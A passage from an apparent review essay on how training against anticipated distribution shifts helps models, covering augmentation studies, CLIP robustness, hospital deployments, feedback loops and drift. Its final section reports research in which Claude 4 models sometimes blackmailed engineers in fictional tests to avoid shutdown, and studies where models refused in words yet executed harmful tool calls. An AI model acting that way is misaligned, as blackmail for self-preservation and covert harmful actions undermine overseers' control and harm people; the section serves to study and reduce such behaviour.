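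The coloured digits are an exception. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that invariant risk minimisation was 11.7 points better than ordinary training when they chose its settings with data from the test domain, but no better when they used data from the training domains. The improvement therefore depended on test-domain data, which a developer who doesn't know the coming shift doesn't have.

The "ordinary training" baseline in this comparison was fairly strong and already included some untargeted protection against distribution shift. For all datasets except the two made of handwritten digits, the researchers fine-tuned a large network and randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured its training pictures. They describe augmentation as removing features, which helps if the edits happen to remove the shortcuts that differ between domains.

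This may explain why Wiles and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained over 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets, and they counted pre-training and augmentation among the methods rather than as parts of the baseline. These two often gave large gains, while methods designed for new domains rarely did much better than simple augmentation.

The best method depended on the shift. When a shortcut matched the label in most of the training data, a network called CycleGAN worked best. It learned to change one attribute of an image, which the developer had to name, and leave the rest alone. When some values of an attribute were rare in training, pre-training on ImageNet worked best. When some values were missing, pre-training and the standard ImageNet augmentations were the most consistent.

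Even these rankings changed from one dataset to another. Pre-training did well on pictures of simple synthetic objects but was not the best method for tissue slides or wildlife photographs. Randomly changing colours was essential on two of the synthetic datasets but harmful on the tissue slides. Wiles and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot tell from the dataset alone which method will work best.

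### Choosing what to randomise

The most favourable results for targeted training on natural shifts come from *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023). The paper used wildlife photographs from different cameras, tissue slides from different hospitals and bird recordings from different microphones, and always tested models on sites absent from training.

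They randomised the input features that vary between sites but don't help predict the label at sites in general, and kept those that vary and do help predict it.

In the wildlife photographs, for example, the exact arrangement of trees behind an animal identifies the camera but is not reliable evidence of the species. Habitat also differs between cameras, but it does help identify the species, because a wild elephant is very unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest. Gao and colleagues therefore cut out each animal and pasted it only onto other backgrounds from cameras that had also recorded its species.

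The table shows their choices and their results at new sites, measured by accuracy for the slides and macro F1 for the other two. Macro F1 combines precision with the share of each species' examples that the model finds, and weights all species equally.

| Data | Randomised | Kept | Best other method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | Details of the background | Habitat | 33.3 | 36.5 |
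| Tissue slides | Colour of the stain | Cell features related to cancer stage | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| Bird recordings | Low-level noise and recording level | Background sounds of the region | 31.8 | 37.8 |

Gao and colleagues found a gain on tissue slides, while Wiles and colleagues found that colour changes did harm on the same dataset, probably because the edits differed. Gao and colleagues changed the colours only by varying the two dyes that pathologists use, which is how slides from different hospitals differ. General colour changes can produce slides that no hospital would make.

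Keeping the useful features also raised scores. On wildlife, models scored 30.2 without augmentation, 34.7 with animals pasted onto backgrounds from any camera, and 36.5 with the selective version. On birds, they scored 27.8 without augmentation, 33.7 with calls pasted onto recordings from any region, and 37.8 with the selective version. The indiscriminate edits thus achieved about 70% of the selective version's gain on wildlife and 60% on birds.

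A linear model explains why extra pictures from the same sites are not enough. Suppose there are D training sites and p features that vary between sites, of which only a few predict the label. If D is smaller than p, the useless features will partly match the useful ones by chance, and a model can identify each site from the useless ones. Let C be the extra error from ignoring all site-dependent features. Gao and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited examples from each site, the average extra error without augmentation is at least

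C × (1 − D / p).

The simulations used 5 useful and 500 useless site-dependent features. With these features and 200 sites, the extra error is at least 60% of C. Randomising the useless features lowers this minimum to at most about 6% of C, given the variation between sites in those simulations. Randomising all site-dependent features leaves the extra error at C, however many sites there are.

These results suggest that training against an anticipated kind of difference helps with new examples of it. The hospitals in the test were new, but the researchers knew that stains vary between hospitals. They did not test the same models on a kind of difference they had left out of their analysis, such as a new scanner with lower resolution.

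Targeted augmentation also helped less when the starting model was stronger. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, which was pre-trained on captioned web images, the augmentation raised its score from 43.5 to 45.5 on wildlife and from 96.0 to 97.1 on tissue slides. Even without targeted augmentation, CLIP scored higher than the smaller networks did with it.

### What makes web-trained models robust

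The original CLIP models were unusually robust. They lose about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lose about 12. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined these differences one at a time in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

To test whether training with captions improves robustness, one study recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. It trained one network on the photographs with their captions, as in CLIP, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The captions gave no additional effective robustness.

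They then did the reverse. They took 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, a dataset on which CLIP does become more robust, and removed most of the language. They pre-trained a network on the pictures alone and fine-tuned it with labels found by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets, close to CLIP's 37.9% and 19.9% after training on the same dataset. Its effective robustness was also similar.

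The wording of the prompts used to turn CLIP into a classifier did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Fang and colleagues got the same effect by mixing in random guesses, since guessing is equally inaccurate on every test set. This is another reason not to judge a model by effective robustness alone.

After also ruling out training-set size and the training objective, they concluded that the robustness comes almost entirely from which images the training data contain. That leaves open whether varied images teach a model to cope with new conditions or whether images from the web already include the test conditions. In the second case, CLIP would be an example of training on the shifts expected in production without anyone having to list them.

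#### Removing images that resemble the test

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this by retraining CLIP on a filtered version of LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that was even more similar to the test image. The remaining LAION images were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's training set was.

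Removing the training images that closely matched ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings, cut 8.3 million of about 201 million images and lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images would be expected to score about 14%. Close matches therefore explained only about 15% of CLIP's 36-point advantage over such a model.

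But the researchers had removed images that looked like particular test images, not all drawings. If the test included a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other animals and objects. They acknowledged that CLIP might combine what it learned from those sketches with what it learned from photographs of dogs.

#### Removing the whole style

In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) addressed this gap. They labeled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used them to build and check automatic style classifiers. Using these classifiers with strict thresholds, they found that at least 7.9% of a LAION set of 200 million images were renditions (about 16 million), compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set (about 5,000).

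The classifiers also showed that the earlier experiment had missed most of the renditions. After images similar to any of six test sets were removed, at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images were still renditions. That is about 12 million, or three quarters of the original number of renditions.

The researchers then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier had identified as natural. This model did noticeably worse on renditions, and they concluded that training on web data only appears to make a model robust to unfamiliar styles. The smaller training set is probably not the main reason, because randomly shrinking ImageNet left effective robustness unchanged. They also found that training on one style gives a model some ability to handle the other.

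The two studies are compatible. CLIP can recognise a sketched dog without having seen similar sketches of dogs, much as a network trained on women's portraits learned to classify men's hair. It does much worse if it has hardly seen any sketches. Training on one kind of shift thus helps across many objects, but the evidence that it helps with new kinds of shift is weaker.

Some older results may overstate robustness because models can gain accuracy from test images that are not shifted. In several popular test sets, including ImageNet-R, at least 5% of the images belong to the opposite style from the one the set is supposed to represent.

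### Distortions that are rare on the web

The same problem affects ImageNet-C. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found web images with noise, blur, fog and compression much like the benchmark's, so those corruptions no longer count as held out for web-trained models.

They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web.

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is another picture of similar colour.
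- Glitched shifts horizontal strips of the image and their colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping figures.
- Stickers covers it with patches from other images.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each distortion has five intensities, and the task uses 16 broad classes, as in the 2018 experiment with people. The researchers tested 58 vision models, and they tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample. They collected 11,400 answers from 19 people in a laboratory.

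Average accuracy on ImageNet-C was close to or above 60%, and scores had levelled off. Scores on LAION-C were much lower on average and varied far more between models, but the best models still matched or beat the best human participants. In 2018, people were much better than networks on most distortions. This large change counts against the view that web-trained models can handle only what they have already seen.

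How much this result counts depends on how new the distortions are. Li and colleagues offer the lower scores as one sign of novelty, but familiar distortions can also be difficult. They also set the highest intensity so that either people or one network would do no better than chance, so the low scores are partly a product of the design. A separate measure uses a network's features to compare the statistics of two image collections, with larger values meaning greater differences. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that the new distortions are less familiar, but it doesn't show that they are absent from the web, where collages and glitch art are easy to find.

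The comparison also can't show why the best models did well, because they differ in design, size and training data. Repeating the style-removal experiment with these distortions would help separate the causes, but this is impractical for recent commercial models because their developers rarely disclose the training images. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both date from 2024, and later models may have trained on LAION-C's distortions since its publication.

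## Evidence from deployed systems

Examples collected from real use contain the differences found in production, including those nobody thought to list. Hospitals are good places to test how much training on such examples helps, because many of them perform the same task with different patients, equipment and routines. Most of the studies below ran models on past records, so they show how a model would have scored in use but not how its use would have changed the data.

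### Learning which hospital took the picture

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

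| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

At each hospital, the model trained on both hospitals' X-rays did about as well as the model trained on that hospital's alone. Its score on the pooled test was high because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. In roughly 73% of the pairs used to compute the pooled AUC, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from NIH, so a model can rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. A rule based only on each hospital's pneumonia rate had a pooled AUC of 0.861.

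The hospital was therefore a shortcut. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but cropping it out would not have removed the shortcut, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether networks use a difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals, Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Equalising the rates made the hospital useless for predicting pneumonia, and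 the researchers could do this without knowing which visual clues identified the hospital. The Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases, though, so the fall there could partly be chance.

Collecting data from a single hospital does not avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers learned only afterwards.

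### Adapting a model to a new hospital

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, studied models that screen emergency patients for COVID-19 using blood tests and vital signs. They trained one model at each of four NHS trusts (groups of English hospitals). They then tested each model at the other three trusts unchanged, with the threshold for flagging a patient reset, and after fine-tuning on half of the local training data. The table gives averages over the three models trained at other trusts. Sensitivity is the percentage of infected patients that the model flags, and the target was 85%.

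| Trust | AUC, unchanged | AUC, fine-tuned | AUC, trained locally | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 75.7 | 80.4 | 81.4 |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 67.2 | 79.2 | 80.1 |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 71.0 | 88.3 | 86.1 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 86.2 |

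Fine-tuning raised the AUC by only 0.007 to 0.020. Sensitivity rose much more at three of the trusts, but resetting the threshold alone produced nearly all of that gain or exceeded it, so most of the improvement came from the threshold. Lowering the threshold doesn't make the model better at telling infected patients from healthy ones, and it flags more healthy patients.

Other studies found that the value of local examples depends on the task. *A deep learning approach for predicting severity of COVID-19 patients* reports no improvement from adding a new hospital's data to the training set. *Improving the performance of machine learning algorithms for health outcomes predictions* covered 18 Brazilian hospitals. At 11 of them, training only on the hospital's own patients gave the best predictions of COVID-19 deaths. Adding patients from other regions slightly lowered performance.

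*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* suggests a reason for such differences. For predicting when patients would leave intensive care, training from scratch on local data matched or beat adapting a model from another hospital on all three outside databases (0.759 against 0.734 on one of them). But for predicting death, the paper recommends adapting the existing model. Discharge depends on factors such as free beds and hospital policy, so the relation between a patient's condition and when they leave differs between hospitals.

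#### What the model loses elsewhere

Few of these studies tested an adapted model at its original hospital. Yang and colleagues used small training steps to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from older data as it learns from new data, but they tested each fine-tuned model only at its new site. *Domain-incremental white blood cell classification with privacy-aware continual learning* found that a network trained on one collection of blood-cell images after another, without any precaution against forgetting, became considerably less accurate on the first collection. A training method designed to preserve earlier learning reduced this drop.

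*Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* shows how much worse a model specialised to one hospital can perform at another, though it compares separately trained models, not one model before and after adaptation. For predicting long stays in intensive care, a model trained in Gainesville, Florida, had an AUC of 0.90 there and 0.82 in Jacksonville. The Jacksonville model scored 0.89 in Jacksonville and 0.79 in Gainesville. A model trained on the pooled data scored 0.89 in both places, within 0.01 of each hospital's own model. For sepsis, the model trained only on Gainesville data scored 0.87 in both places.

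Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other, as it did between kinds of adversarial noise. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, predicted deaths among 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but not the reverse. Training on data from all seven raised the AUC by about 0.04 at both types of hospital.

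Training a model at the hospital where it will be used can improve its average performance there but make it worse at finding some types of lesion. *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* compared a locally trained model with one from another hospital. The local model found more lesions of three types but fewer of two others, and the paper describes both declines as clinically important.

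### What production logs leave out

Production logs are incomplete, partly because the correct answer often arrives late. A model that predicts death within two weeks, like the one in Toronto, cannot be trained on yesterday's patients because their two-week outcomes are not yet known. Subasri and colleagues therefore built a monitor that looks for shifts without using labels. Such a monitor can detect a change in the patients, but it may miss a change in outcomes among the same kind of patient.

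In some cases, the correct label never becomes available. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, and a court learns whether prisoners reoffend only if it releases them. A hiring model that wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant will never receive the examples that would correct it.

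Rare failures are also likely to be missing from the production data a developer reviews. If an assistant makes a dangerous mistake in one conversation out of 10,000 and its developer reviews 5,000 random conversations, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains the mistake. The developer would then have no examples of it to train on, even though a service with a million conversations a day would make the mistake about 100 times daily.

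#### A feedback loop in numbers

A model can also affect which examples enter its own training data. Ensign and colleagues studied software that sends police to areas where records show the most crime. In their simplest model, the records include only crimes that patrols discover. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 11/21 of them, or 52.4%, to B.

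Each area starts with 100 recorded crimes, so patrols are evenly split at first. The first 1,000 patrols find about 50 crimes in A and 55 in B, and the software then sends slightly more patrols to B. B now has more recorded crimes both because it has more crime and because it gets more patrols. The table uses averages and ignores chance.

| Patrols so far | Recorded crimes in A | Recorded crimes in B | Share of patrols sent to B |
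|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 3,300 | 259 | 285 | 52.4% |
| 19,500 | 1,000 | 1,259 | 56% |
| 242,000 | 10,000 | 15,849 | 61% |
| 2.8 million | 100,000 | 199,526 | 67% |

The share is correct after about 3,300 patrols, but the software keeps retraining and overshoots. Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually sends every patrol to B. The drift is slow here because the two crime rates are close. More data make the error worse, whereas a developer would normally expect them to reduce it.

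Chance can do more damage early on. If both areas have the same crime rate and start with one recorded crime each, the long-run share of patrols sent to area A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, B's share settles at 62.4% if these reports have 10% of the weight in the data and at 53.6% if they have half. Both figures are above the 52.4% that would match the true crime rates of 10% and 11%. Dividing the crimes found in each area by the number of patrols sent there would recover those rates, provided that both areas continue to get some patrols. Logs therefore need to include where the system searched as well as what it found.

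#### When predictions change the outcome

When doctors act on a predicted risk, the care they give can lower the actual risk and make the prediction wrong. Suppose a group of patients would have a 30% risk of an emergency without extra care, and doctors give enough extra care to lower that risk by half a point for every percentage point predicted. The first model predicts 30%, so the actual rate falls to 15%. A model retrained on the resulting records predicts 15%, doctors give less care, and the rate rises to 22.5%. After more rounds of retraining, the prediction and the rate settle at 20%. If the extra care lowered the risk by a full point for every point predicted, the predictions would alternate between 30% and 0% forever.

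*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives general conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model. One condition is that the data respond only mildly to changes in the model, as in the first case. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that when the response is strong, a stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute.

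Even a stable model can mislead doctors. The prediction of 20% is accurate for patients who receive the extra care, but their risk without it is still 30%, so a doctor who takes 20% as the risk without extra care will provide too little. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses this kind of updating and shows that results can get worse even as the method for fitting the model improves.

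Generative models can affect their future training data more directly, because their outputs end up on the web. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that retraining on such data can make a model more useful while amplifying its biases. If 60% of ambiguous pictures belong to class A, a model that always gives the likelier answer labels all of them A, which pushes the next training set further towards A. The proportion stays the same if the model instead answers A 60% of the time. In the paper's experiments with images and text, models that behaved more like this second case also tended to be more stable.

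### Training on last year's examples

Even a perfect log contains only past data, and conditions can change after it is collected. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and applied it to visits from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, the model had an average AUC of 0.875 over the six years. Retraining every six months raised this to 0.893, and retraining every three months gave no further benefit, at 0.892. The unchanged model deteriorated mainly during the pandemic, between 2020 and 2022. Its average daily error in predicting how many beds patients would need rose from 0.04 during training to 7.42.

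In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that updating a model when a monitor detected signs of a shift improved its predictions during the pandemic. Their records also show how hard it is to forecast which changes will matter. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage, and the monitor found no shift. At another hospital, the number of orders for two other blood tests changed, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

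*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela et al., 2022) found that performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites this figure but warns against reading it as the share of medical tools that will deteriorate. According to Vela and colleagues, regular retraining requires a signal that it is time to retrain, a reliable automatic process and constant access to recent correct answers. *High Time for Pathology AI* also recommends finding the cause of a shift before retraining, and being able to return to the previous version.

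#### Reports without a comparison group

An account of a single system can show that a failure is possible and sometimes identify its cause, as Zech and colleagues did with the scanners at Mount Sinai. Because organisations choose which cases to publish, such accounts cannot establish how common the failure is. Comparing scores before and after retraining also cannot establish that retraining helped.

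In the emergency-visit simulation, the original model scored 0.860 on the 2016–2017 data and 0.875 later, although nobody had changed it. A hospital that retrained every six months and compared only its scores before and after would have seen a gain of 0.033, from 0.860 to 0.893. The retrained model scored only 0.018 higher than the unchanged one, so nearly half of the apparent gain did not come from retraining.

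Developers can get this comparison by running the old model silently on the same cases as the new one. But if the new model's predictions affect treatment, they also affect the outcomes used to score the old model. Randomly assigning patients or clinics to one model or the other would be a fairer test.

### Safety training in chat and behaviour in agentic tasks

Language model developers face a similar problem when they train a model mostly on conversations and customers then use it as an agent that calls software tools and acts over many steps. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which models from the Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid a shutdown. Nearly all of the models' training against harmful behaviour had consisted of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that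 the lack of tool use in this training was largely responsible. The chat training had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat, but in agentic scenarios the model tended to fall back on what it had learned from text about how an AI would behave.

The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on the kind of example its training had lacked, using synthetic scenarios similar to the tests, and measured how often it still misbehaved in the tests.

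| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Chats in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice chats involved no tools, and the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on the chats also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Chat data can therefore improve agentic behaviour, although the original chat data had not improved it enough.

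The content of the responses seems to have mattered more than whether they came from chats. Claude rewrote each response in the advice chats to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. Claude rewrote only the chat responses, so comparing the chats with the agentic scenarios does not fully isolate the effect of using chats.

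Training on scenarios similar to the tests also made the tests less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on test-like scenarios. The two models differ in other ways, so the fine-tuning experiments are better evidence. All the results come from a developer testing its own models.

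Independent researchers have found that other models refuse harmful requests in chat but act on some of them when given tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, first as plain chat and then with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Command R 7B had the lowest rate because it seldom used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

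The requests in the versions with tools also named the tool to use, so tool access may not explain the whole difference. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing text and actions in the same response. All six models tested sometimes refused a request in words while carrying it out through a tool. Across the six, 219 such cases remained even when the instructions stressed safety.

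Adding tool descriptions to chat training can narrow the gap somewhat. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to existing training conversations, without changing the users' requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the agentic tests improved slightly faster than with the original conversations.
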